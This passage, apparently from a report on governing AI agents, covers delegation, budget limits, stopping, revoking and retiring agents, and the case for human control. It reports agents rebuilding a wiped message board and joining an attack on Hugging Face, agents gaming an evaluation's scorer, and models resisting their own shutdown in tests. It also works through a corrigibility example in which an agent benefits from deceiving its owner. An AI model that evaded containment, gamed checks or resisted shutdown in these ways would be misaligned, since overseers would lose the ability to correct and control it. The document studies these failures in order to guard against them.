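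Even an agent that only passes on its own permissions should need separate permission to do so. For example, if the invoice agent shares its right to pay with an agent that reads suppliers' websites, the right is no wider than before, but a hostile web page could now trigger a payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests "meta-permissions" that govern which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent may be good at a task but unable to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. It should then ask an outside verifier to check and approve the transfer.

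One way to control this is to specify who may receive a grant. *AgentCap* (2026), a system of signed permission tokens for agents, requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types, with a maximum delegation depth. The company could have a rule that lets invoice agents delegate to invoice readers, but no such rule for web readers. The software would then reject the transfer to the web reader, regardless of the invoice agent's assessment of it.

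A complete ban on passing on permissions tends to weaken security, although it would be a simpler rule. Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that it leads to shared credentials and excess privilege. If the invoice agent needs help and can't issue a narrower permission, it may give the helper its own bank token.

### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that an agent passing on authority can pass on at most what it holds. Write $A(x)$ for the set of calls that agent $x$ may make. If $x$ passes authority to $y$, the rule requires

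$$A(y) \subseteq A(x)$$

As with the limit on what new agents receive, no descendant can then exceed the first grant, which we can call $A_0$. The proof is by induction on generations:

1. The first agent, in generation 0, holds $A_0$ and nothing more.
2. Suppose every agent in generation $n$ holds a subset of $A_0$. An agent $y$ in the next generation got its authority from a parent $x$ in generation $n$, so $A(y) \subseteq A(x) \subseteq A_0$.

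The result therefore holds for every generation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) makes the same argument for skills, which are packaged abilities that can call one another.

The proof assumes that software checks every link and that an agent gets authority from nowhere else. But Bucci and colleagues point out that an agent may combine the authority it receives with permissions it holds independently. Suppose the purchasing department lets an agent add suppliers to the approved list, and the finance department lets the same agent pay approved suppliers. Neither department has passed on more authority than it had, but the agent can now invent a supplier and pay it. To prevent this, somebody has to review all of an agent's permissions together.

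The proof also needs a way to tell whether one grant is narrower than another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares their purposes, kinds of data, operations, permitted output destinations, and the number of further delegations allowed. That number must fall with each delegation, so every chain ends. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send output to the user and to internal systems. It can create a formatting helper that may send output only to the user. If it tries to create one that can also send data to an outside web address, the software refuses before the helper receives any work.

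Some permissions are harder to compare. A person can see that reading customer case 123 is narrower than reading all support records, an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, but software needs a rule to determine this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that such orderings remain specific to each domain. Sometimes neither permission is narrower. Suppose the invoice agent, which can pay listed suppliers up to 5,000 euros, wants to create a helper that can pay any supplier up to 500. The helper's limit is lower but its choice of payees is wider, so neither grant contains the other. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has the infrastructure, not the agent, compute the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope of the helper's role. The helper could then pay listed suppliers up to 500 euros.

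The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each step in a chain of agents as an intuition that a few early sources share rather than a settled consensus. The mathematics is sound, but there is less evidence on how well the rule works in real chains.

### Ten sub-agents and one weekly limit

Sub-agents can multiply a spending limit just as copies of an agent can, and attenuation doesn't prevent it. Suppose the invoice agent starts ten sub-agents and gives each its own payment grant with the same 40,000-euro weekly limit. Each sub-agent has the same permissions as its parent, but together they can spend 400,000 euros a week, or 440,000 if the parent keeps paying too.

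The induction correctly shows that each call by a sub-agent is one the invoice agent could have made, but it doesn't cover how many calls the sub-agents make in total. Ten agents can share the right to read a folder without using it up, but money that one agent spends is no longer available to the others. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two child agents can hold the same scope while only one may use the last unit of a budget.

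Existing designs often leave open how quotas interact with delegation. *Mandato* lists this among its unsolved design points. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a working token format in which software rejects any delegation that widens the scope. The tokens include a budget, but Zhu and Wang note that it is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, so other software has to track the total.

One solution is to divide the limit. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that each agent's own spending $c_A$ and the budgets $B_i$ of its children fit within its budget $B_A$:

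$$c_A + \sum_i B_i \le B_A$$

Another induction, from the bottom of the tree up, shows that total spending stays within the first budget. An agent without children spends at most its own budget. If each child's whole branch spends at most $B_i$, then the parent's branch spends at most $c_A + \sum_i B_i$, which is at most $B_A$. With ten equal shares, each sub-agent gets 4,000 euros a week, so none can pay a 4,500-euro invoice, even in a week when the other nine spend nothing.

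The alternative is a shared balance that all ten draw on. It wastes nothing, but the software has to check and reduce the balance in one indivisible step. Suppose 4,000 euros are left and two sub-agents each try to pay 3,500. If both read the balance before either payment reduces it, both payments go through, and the company has spent 3,000 euros more than the balance allowed.

This has happened with money that agents spend on AI models. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 software frameworks, and 11 of the overruns involved this kind of race between sub-agents. In Khan's experiment, an unprotected shared budget overran in all 30 trials, while three properly protected versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never did. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because it contains only reported cases. But the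 experiment suggests that the problem is easy to fix if programmers remember to protect the budget.

A lock doesn't prevent overspending when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang describe a budget for two payments, one by worker A and one by worker B. B makes its payment. A sends its request, but the reply never arrives, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns its share to the pool. B spends that share too, and then A's payment goes through, bringing the total to three. They solve this by keeping an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened to it, though some money may then stay blocked for a long time or even permanently.

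They also prove that keeping a shared unit available to workers that have lost contact with one another risks an overspend. If the ten sub-agents must keep paying during a network failure, the company has to divide at least part of the limit among them beforehand. Otherwise they must wait until the connection returns.

### A person for each grant, or automatic grants

There are two main positions on who should grant permissions to agents. One is that a human should make each grant, because a grant usually outlasts any single action, so a mistake in it can be repeated many times. A human may also know something that isn't in any database, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, and can be held accountable for the decision.

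Tomašev and colleagues would instead match the procedure to the risk. For routine tasks with low stakes and easily reversible effects, agents would get standing permissions automatically, based on criteria such as membership of an organisation, safety certificates or a sufficient reputation score. In areas such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, with human approval or third-party authorisation where appropriate. Low-trust agents would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation would work with little intervention.

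Automatic grants can be much narrower than manual ones, as well as saving time, which is the usual argument for them. If the invoice agent pays 200 invoices a week, a person who takes 30 seconds to grant permission for each spends 100 minutes a week doing so. The head of finance would rather sign one grant for 90 days, whereas software can issue 200 separate permissions, each covering one invoice and lasting a minute. Bucci and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions, so requiring a human for every grant may well result in wider grants.

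Automatic grants depend on somebody deciding what counts as routine. A person who writes the rule that payments under 500 euros are low-risk has in effect approved all of them in advance. That can be a good human decision, provided the agent doesn't rate its own requests. Tomašev and colleagues' criteria are stricter than they may look. Reading an invoice is routine, but a bank transfer of 300 euros doesn't clearly qualify. The amount is small, but the transfer is hard to reverse once the money has gone to a fraudster.

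Track records are a weaker basis for granting an agent more permissions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Zhang and Zhang (2026) add in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that past success doesn't show that an agent will resist malicious instructions hidden in a document. They also point out that the evidence often comes from the same session whose permissions would be expanded, so the agent partly controls whether it gets them.

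Their answer is to let the record count, but only below a fixed ceiling. The user sets the ceiling $B$ when making the grant. If the system proposes authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent gets

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only on specified evidence, and never beyond $B$ without a new grant from the user. The head of finance could set the ceiling at 5,000 euros per payment and start the agent at 500. After 100 undisputed payments the software might raise the limit to 2,000, and after one complaint drop it back to 500. But if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the only firm guarantee is that no payment will exceed 5,000 euros. She should therefore choose a ceiling she would accept even if the agent used all of it from the first day.

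Zhang and Zhang's proposal is a theoretical model, and its guarantee holds only if every protected action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter. Under the proposal, each grant also lists the changes that can be made to the agent without suspending the grant. If the vendor replaces the invoice agent's model, which made the 100 undisputed payments, and the list doesn't cover such a change, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the next payment is only 20 euros.

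## Suspension and retirement: stopping an agent for now and for good

A suspended agent can't act, but everything it needs to start again still exists. If a monitor suspends the invoice agent because the vendor has replaced the model it runs on, the agent keeps its account, its mandate and its queue of invoices, and the head of finance can resume it the same afternoon. If the company retires the agent, nobody can resume it, and somebody else has to pay the suppliers.

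A mistaken suspension usually causes only a delay, so it makes sense to let many parties order one quickly and on little evidence. A mistaken retirement can destroy records and leave work that other people rely on undone, and weeks may pass before anyone notices. Retirement therefore calls for preparation and a decision by someone who knows what the agent does. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend themselves, splits retirement into two steps. The first step deletes the agent's grants, so that nothing can run as that agent again, and the later step deletes its memory.

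*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the stranger had been able to suspend the agent but do nothing more, the owner could have switched it back on.

### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

One reasonable rule is that any monitor, human or software, may suspend an agent, but only a named human may resume it. Resuming is more restricted because restarting a faulty agent can repeat the problem that led to its suspension, while stopping a healthy one wastes some time. And if software could lift a suspension, an attacker who fooled that software could resume any suspended agent.

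Zhu's organisation of agents follows part of this rule. Supervisors can halt tasks, but a reviewer must authorise halting a whole group of agents. If the reviewer has failed, an automatic tripwire or a human can bypass it. Only a human can stop the entire organisation. However, an AI reviewer may restart a halted task, so the asymmetric rule is stricter about restarts.

Resuming an agent gets less attention than stopping one. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping and none fully specified when operation may resume. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI, recounted in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), suggests why rules for resuming matter. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used shared credentials to build a message board. The experiments were halted and the board's storage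 was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whoever resumes an agent should therefore have to state what has changed since the alarm that led to the stop.

Under the asymmetric rule, people must also clear false alarms. Suppose the company runs 100 agents like the invoice agent, each making 200 payments a week, and a monitor wrongly flags one payment in 1,000. That causes 20 mistaken suspensions a week. If each agent waits an average of four hours for its named human, the company loses 80 agent-hours a week. With five monitors that err independently, there are about 100 mistaken suspensions a week and the company loses about 400 agent-hours. At 15 minutes per case, people spend 25 hours a week restarting agents that were working correctly, and they will probably start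 to do so without investigating the alarms.

At a larger scale, the rule only works if monitors can do something milder than suspend an agent. If every action that Anthropic's software blocked in August had also suspended the agent that attempted it, people would have had to clear over 21,000 suspensions that month, or nearly 700 a day.

Failing to stop something when necessary can also do harm. In February 2026 a man caught in an escalator near Boston lay there for more than twenty minutes while people walked past the stop button, and he later died. Perez uses the case to show that even a button anyone may press can go unused. Perez also had two language models code reports of harm from AI systems, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. This is a reason to tolerate quite a few false alarms, at least where a stop is harmless.

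A false alarm is less disruptive when it triggers a narrower stop. Zhan and colleagues compared narrower and broader stops in a smart home, where a planning agent had given an assistant a corrupted schedule and the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Blocking the schedule at its source was too late, and 13 faulty commands still reached a lamp. Blocking every device command stopped those 13, but also stopped an unrelated agent's 10 commands. Withdrawing only the assistant's permission to control the lamp stopped all the faulty commands without affecting the other agent. The assistant also kept answering questions, though its answers still drew on the corrupted schedule. A monitor could similarly suspend the invoice agent's payments to one supplier.

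### Carrying out a stop

Suppose a monitor notices that the invoice agent is about to pay a supplier whose account number changed yesterday. The first step in stopping the agent is to block new actions. The payment software should enforce this block, because it will then work whatever the agent does. In controlled tests that Perez reviews, some recent models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. The system should also stop issuing new permissions at this point, or the agent could start a helper while it is being stopped.

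The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, in case it can reach the bank without going through the payment software. For a suspension, the administrator can disable the credentials instead of deleting them. If the agent has been agreeing payment dates with suppliers, the company should also tell them the agent can no longer do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but the principal may still be bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation.

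Some calls will already be on their way when an agent is suspended. Bucci and colleagues describe this race as unavoidable, because a permission can be used and revoked at the same time. The company can discard a payment that the software hasn't sent yet, and ask the bank to cancel one that is waiting there. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, the agent shouldn't simply try again after it resumes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

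A confirmation that the software has cancelled a task is weak evidence that these calls have stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular agent frameworks, using small fixed programs without any AI model. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (a parallel strand of the same program) could complete its action after the cancellation had reached the caller. The sixth, written in JavaScript, had the same problem even with tools that didn't use a separate thread. Some frameworks also let an action finish after reporting that it had timed out. These tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

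Stopping an agent must also stop its sub-agents. *L3M* retires them before their parent, starting with the deepest. In the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, invalidating the parent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. Revocation is harder when sub-agents hold tokens that other services accept without checking with the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of agents that hold such tokens, because there is no clear way to pass a revocation down the chain immediately.

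Stopping every sub-agent can also be wrong. If the invoice agent and a purchasing agent share a helper that reads documents, shutting the helper down would interrupt legitimate purchasing work, but leaving it running might let it finish a job for the invoice agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lets such a helper continue only if another authorisation that is still valid covers its work and formally replaces the old one.

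They also ask when anyone may conclude that the stop has worked. Their system reports an authorisation as finished, still live or indeterminate, and never treats running out of time as success. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the authorisation at its source stopped an action the agent had already scheduled. The action failed only when the service that would carry it out also had a block in place. The result is indeterminate if a bank offers no way to check or block pending payments and those payments never expire.

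### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Some services check a credential's signature and expiry date themselves, without contacting whoever issued it. This is fast and works offline, but the service has no way to learn about a revocation. The agent can then keep acting until the credential expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, writes the greatest possible number of further actions as

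$$V = v \cdot T$$

where $v$ is the agent's speed and $T$ is the credential's lifetime. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute with a credential valid for 60 minutes can take up to $20 \times 60 = 1{,}200$ further actions. With a 5-minute credential it can take up to 100. These are worst cases, in which the decision to stop comes just after the agent gets a fresh credential. If the decision comes at a random moment, the averages are 600 and 50.

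A person clicking through a website might make one request a second, so a one-minute delay in revoking access allows 60 unwanted requests. Automated systems can reach 10,000 operations a second, according to Parakhin, which would allow 600,000 in the same minute. Access systems that were fast enough for employees may therefore be too slow for agents.

There are several ways to reduce the exposure. For an agent at 20 actions a minute, they compare like this:

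| Method | Most actions after revocation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Credential valid for 60 minutes | 1,200 | Long exposure |
| Credential valid for 5 minutes | 100 | Frequent renewals |
| Revocation message that arrives in 30 seconds | 10 | Every service must be reachable |
| Credential valid for 50 actions | 50 | Slow agents can keep it for a long time |

Short-lived credentials need frequent renewal. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform had a single 5-minute credential, the issuer would handle 100 renewals a second. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) says that delay grows with the depth of a delegation chain if each level must remain revocable.

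A faster agent gains nothing under a limit on the number of actions, because it only uses up its allowance sooner. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step and the system revoked its access. A credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 further calls, a revocation message that took five steps allowed 500, and a limit of 50 calls allowed 50. All three results follow from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test any real service. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so sub-agents can multiply it just as they can a spending limit. An agent that acts once a day could keep a 50-action credential for seven weeks, which is a good reason to give the credential an expiry date as well.

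### Leases

A lease is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. Stopping an agent that holds an ordinary long-lived credential requires a message to get through, but a lease runs out even if the company loses contact with the invoice agent. This only helps if renewal has conditions, such as the agent's task still being open and no monitor having flagged a problem, because a lease that software always renews is in effect a permanent credential.

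Zhu gives each agent one lease per task:

$$\gamma = \langle a, \tau, P, Q, b, t_0, t_{\text{exp}}, q \rangle$$

Here $a$ is the agent, $\tau$ the task, $P$ what the agent may access, $Q$ what it may change in the organisation, $b$ its budget, $t_0$ and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the start and end times, and $q$ a handle for revoking the lease. The lease ends when the agent completes the task, runs out of time or money, fails to send a regular signal that it is still running, or receives an order to halt. An agent without a task has almost no authority, so there is little to revoke.

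Before a proposed change $e$ takes effect, ordinary software checks it against the organisation's current state $S_t$:

$$\text{Valid}(e, S_t) = \text{Schema}(e) \land \text{LeaseActive}(e, \Gamma_t) \land \text{Authorized}(e, P_t, Q_t) \land \text{Precondition}(e, S_t)$$

The request must have the right form, belong to one of the active leases $\Gamma_t$, fall within what the agent may access and change, and fit the current situation. For example, an invoice must still be unpaid when the agent tries to pay it.

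Zhu's "fail-closed" proposition assumes that every material action goes through this check and that nobody can forge an expired or revoked lease. If these assumptions hold, agents can make no further material changes once the system stops issuing leases and revokes the active ones, because no active lease remains and the check rejects any request without one.

The proposition depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Zhu says that a side channel, a shared credential or a tool that bypasses the check would invalidate it. If the invoice agent still has the clerk's old bank token, revoking the agent's lease won't stop it from logging in to the bank directly. The software that makes the check must also register the end of a lease immediately. Zhu therefore keeps the list of active leases and the stop switch separate from the organisation's other records, so that they still work if the rest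 fails. Even then, the proposition covers only changes made after the lease ends, not a payment that the bank has already accepted.

Failing closed means a fault in the leasing system stops agents that have done nothing wrong. Bucci and colleagues think refusing should be the default when software can't confirm an agent's authority, but they accept exceptions for emergency access, safety-critical systems, and cases where refusing does more harm than continuing. They want designers to justify each exception explicitly.

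### When an abrupt stop does harm

Suppose the invoice agent has 40 invoices to pay on Tuesday, and a monitor stops it during the 23rd, after the bank has accepted the payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid. Seventeen suppliers are still waiting for their money. When the head of finance resumes the agent, it sees that invoice 23 isn't marked as paid and pays it again.

Some frameworks can cause this double payment by themselves. In Khan's tests, both versions of LangGraph, a widely used framework, restarted an interrupted step from the beginning, so any action in that step before the pause happened twice. Three other frameworks saved the finished work and didn't repeat it. A company can also protect itself by giving each payment a unique reference, provided the bank refuses to process the same reference twice.

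The problem is worse in industrial plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the very release of material it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut them down in a fixed sequence of steps. The EU's AI Act likewise requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez objects that the Act leaves open what counts as safe.

For the invoice agent, a safe state might be one in which no payment is half done and the records match the bank's. The agent could reach this state by finishing the current invoice before stopping, but it shouldn't if the monitor stopped it because that invoice looks fraudulent. Zhu's leases use a finish-or-cancel rule, set in advance, for calls already under way. The head of finance could set a rule that lets the current payment finish after a routine stop, but cancels it after a fraud alarm if the bank still allows that. Somebody would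 then compare the agent's records with the bank's before the agent resumes.

### Retiring an agent

Retirement often starts with someone deleting the agent from a dashboard. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* compares this with an employee's departure, after which a company normally collects keys, reassigns work and keeps the files. The article promotes the approach of Sprinto, whose product registers AI systems and manages their retirement, but it usefully lists what gets left behind.

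Shared credentials are the first difficulty. If the invoice agent uses the same bank token as two other programs, the company can't revoke the token without breaking those programs, so it must first give each of them its own. An expert in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends giving each agent its own key from the start, which avoids the problem. Access can also survive in another company's settings. For instance, Google's cloud service may still trust sign-in tokens from the Microsoft system where the agent ran.

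The agent may also have scheduled a job for next week or handed half a task to another agent. Someone has to find this work and decide whether to finish, reassign or cancel it. A draft email to a supplier can be deleted, but if the bank is due to execute a payment order on the first of the month, someone must deal with it before the agent is retired.

Duties that nobody recorded are harder to find. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that keeps a customer's record up to date. A separate system reads that record every Monday to prepare renewal offers. After the agent is retired, the offers still go out, but with old information. No error appears, because the record still exists.

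IT Brew's experts recommend reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity and mapping what depends on the agent. The review should catch weekly and monthly work, but an annual task, such as preparing figures for the auditors, has only about a one in six chance of falling within any given 60 days. The experts also advise deactivating the agent before removing it, so the company can quickly restore it. A suspension can therefore serve as a trial retirement. If nobody complains for a few months, the agent probably has no forgotten duties, although this test can also miss annual tasks.

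The company may have to explain an agent's decisions long after retiring it. In another of Help Net Security's examples, an agent helps decide loan applications for 18 months, and two years after it is replaced, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons. To answer, the company needs to know which model and prompt were in use on the day of the rejection, what data the agent saw, which tools it called and what policy was in force. A copy of the agent's final configuration shows only how it was set up on its last day, and routine cleanup may have deleted the logs by the time the lawyer asks.

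This conflicts with some security advice. One of IT Brew's experts describes cleaning up so thoroughly that it is almost as if the agent had never existed. The company can meet both aims by removing whatever could still enable action and keeping the records needed to explain past decisions. It should revoke tokens, delete scheduled jobs and remove trust settings, but keep decision records for as long as someone might challenge a decision. It should also sort the agent's working memory, which can mix customer data that the company should delete with evidence that it must keep.

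Help Net Security proposes recording when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under that identity. If the last action came later, the retirement has failed. The test is easy to run, but it can't detect an agent acting through a credential it shares with others.

A person can go through all of this for the invoice agent, but not for every sub-agent that reads one document and stops. When the number of agents is steady, as many end each hour as begin, so the limits on human approval of new agents apply to retirement too. Sub-agents from an approved template can retire automatically, provided the template gives them no lasting duties and the system keeps their records.

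### When the vendor retires the model

An agent is distinct from the model it runs on. The invoice agent can switch to a new model and remain the same agent, with the same owner, duties and history. The company can also retire the agent while the vendor continues to offer the model to others. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also separates an agent's lasting identity from any one running copy, so a restart doesn't interrupt the agent's authority or records.

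The vendor may withdraw a model without asking the owners of the agents that use it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. An invoice agent that depended on Fable 5 would have stopped working for almost three weeks, even if its mandate was valid, its bank token worked and its owner was attentive.

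In effect, the vendor has suspended the agent, and if the model never returns, the owner must either find a replacement model or retire the agent. The invoice agent's mandate names its model version, so the head of finance has to sign a new mandate if the model is replaced. She could approve and test a second model beforehand, ideally from another vendor. Otherwise, she may have to either leave invoices unpaid or use an untested agent.

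Retiring a model also makes its past decisions harder to explain, because the company that used it can no longer run it on the same input. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as Anthropic exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models. Anthropic could use the preserved weights to bring a model back, but the commitment doesn't give customers continued access, so a lender that may need to explain a rejected loan still has to keep its own records.

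## Why keep these decisions with humans

A company could let software make all five lifecycle decisions. The invoice agent would then create its own helpers, and another agent would approve its requests for a higher limit. The argument for leaving these decisions to people has four premises:

1. An agent that controls lifecycle decisions can remove every other limit on it.
2. Nobody can yet establish in advance that it would use this power as its principals want.
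3. Mistakes in lifecycle decisions are harder to reverse than mistakes in single actions.
4. People can make these decisions well enough at the rate they arise.

The last premise is as necessary as the rest, because a person who decides badly or too late doesn't protect anyone.

### Removing every other limit

The invoice agent can pay at most 5,000 euros at a time, only to listed suppliers, and a monitor can suspend it. If the agent also controlled lifecycle decisions, these controls would work only until it changed them. It could raise its own limit, give itself access to the supplier list, resume itself after a suspension, or retire the monitor.

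An agent with just one of these powers can often get around limits on the others. For example, an agent that may create others with any permissions doesn't need to change its own, because the new agent can do what the first one can't. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they require that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

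The power to suspend is weaker, which is one reason it is fairly safe to let software stop agents. An agent that can only stop others can't raise its own limit, and it gains nothing by suspending the monitor if the payment software rejects all payments while the monitor is off.

An agent could not remove *every* limit, because other organisations set some of them. The bank caps the invoice agent's token at 50,000 euros, and the company cannot change that. But raising the cap is also a decision about permissions, and if an agent at the bank made it, the same problem would arise there. So the argument mainly supports keeping the outermost limits under human control, and an agent could control quite a lot within them.

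### Vouching for an agent in advance

Handing these powers to an agent would be harmless if someone could show beforehand that it would use them only as its principals want. Soares and colleagues explain why this is difficult for an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. If the score counts paid invoices, shutting the agent down or changing its goal would mean fewer paid invoices, so the agent scores higher by preventing both. Even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still maximises the score it has.

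A corrigible agent, as they define it, does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, even as it creates new agents or modifies itself.

Soares and colleagues studied a small part of this problem, how to design an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to have no incentive to prevent a press, to have no incentive to cause one, to build only sub-agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal. They knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

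An obvious attempt is to give the agent its normal score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the invoice agent can work normally, which scores 10, and its owner then presses the button half the time. It can instead hide a suspicious payment, which costs some effort and scores 9, but lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Or it can cause alarm on purpose, which also scores 9 and raises the chance to 90%. Its expected scores are:

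| Behaviour | Formula | $c = 5$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | $5 + 0.5c$ | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Hide the payment | $8.1 + 0.1c$ | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Cause alarm | $0.9 + 0.9c$ | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 5, the agent does best by deceiving its owner. With a reward of 15, it does best by misbehaving until she shuts it down. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general when the reward is too low or too high. In their simple model, the agent gains nothing by influencing the button if the reward equals the most it could score without a press, which is 10 here. But it still isn't fully corrigible, because it has no reason to spend any effort repairing the button if it breaks.

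They think penalizing deception doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has the incentive.

This theory applies only loosely to present agents, because developers train language models on text and feedback and don't write an explicit utility function for them. The theorems therefore don't predict what any particular product will do, and tests are more informative. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a press account of unpublished tests, and the tests concerned the model's actions, not decisions about agents.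 Still, if an agent doesn't reliably stay within the scope others set for it, that is a reason not to let it set its own.

The tests showed before the public release that a model can leave its scope, but a model that passes has been checked only in the situations that the testers thought of. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example from the investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat the evaluation's scorer were usually ones whose task was impossible, which the evaluators had not intended. A test with only solvable tasks might well have missed this behaviour. Checking that an agent understands its limits isn't enough either, because the agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely limited what they did.

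*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that a company loses safeguards when it replaces an employee with an agent. Employees work under supervision and professional obligations, and they risk losing their careers or facing legal consequences. These safeguards help justify letting employees hire people and grant access, even though nobody can vouch for a new employee in advance. Agents don't face penalties in the same way. Kolt similarly doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions people can't interpret. In addition, 100 agents running on the same model may all have the same flaw, while 100 employees are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day.

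### Which mistakes can be undone

The third premise is false as a general rule. The company can cancel a bad grant in a minute, but it may never recover a payment from a fraudster. A mistaken suspension is also easy to undo, while an agent that administers medication can do permanent harm with one action. A wrong grant can cause losses for 90 days, and a wrong payment costs 5,000 euros at most, but the size of a loss is separate from whether the decision can be reversed.

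Some lifecycle mistakes damage the means of correcting them. If somebody lets an invoice agent edit its own logs, nobody may notice the wrong payments that follow. If the agent has created helpers that aren't on the register, cancelling the agent's grant may not stop them. And if the company deletes an agent's records when it retires the agent, it can't restore them if the retirement turns out to be a mistake.

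Mistakes also become harder to reverse as other work comes to depend on them. Sunehag illustrates this with a simple model in which $n$ workers must fill $n$ roles. Each role has exactly one suitable worker, and the only way to find out who suits a role is to try. Working out the whole assignment can take

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

trials, after which each request takes a single step. For 50 agents, that is up to 1,225 trials. If the company later replaces ten of them with new agents that fill the vacated roles in an unknown order, it may need another 45. Real agents usually come with some description of what they can do, so these numbers are pessimistic. But they suggest why a company might keep an arrangement it never approved, once the arrangement works and a new one would have to start from nothing.

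Companies can make many lifecycle decisions easier to reverse, for example by giving every grant an expiry date and suspending agents for a while before retiring them. The more consistently they do this, the less they need a person for each decision. People are most needed for decisions that widen an agent's authority for a long time, weaken the controls on it, or destroy something.

### Whether people decide well enough

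Even a person with perfect judgment can't make these decisions well if they arrive too fast. Thirty seconds is hardly enough time to read a mandate. If a company runs 30,000 agents at a time and replaces each one after a week, spending half an hour on each approval would occupy about 90 people at any moment. A large company could afford this for important agents, but not for helpers that last a few seconds.

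How good the decisions are matters just as much. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a simple model of when an agent benefits from leaving a decision to a human. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth some unknown amount $U$ to the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
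- It can wait and let the human either allow the action or switch it off.

In the version that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates, the human knows $U$ and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A perfectly rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$, and

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

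because for every possible value of $U$, the human's choice is at least as good as always acting or always switching off. The robot can't lose by waiting, and it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good.

For example, suppose an action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.8 and $-30$ with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$$

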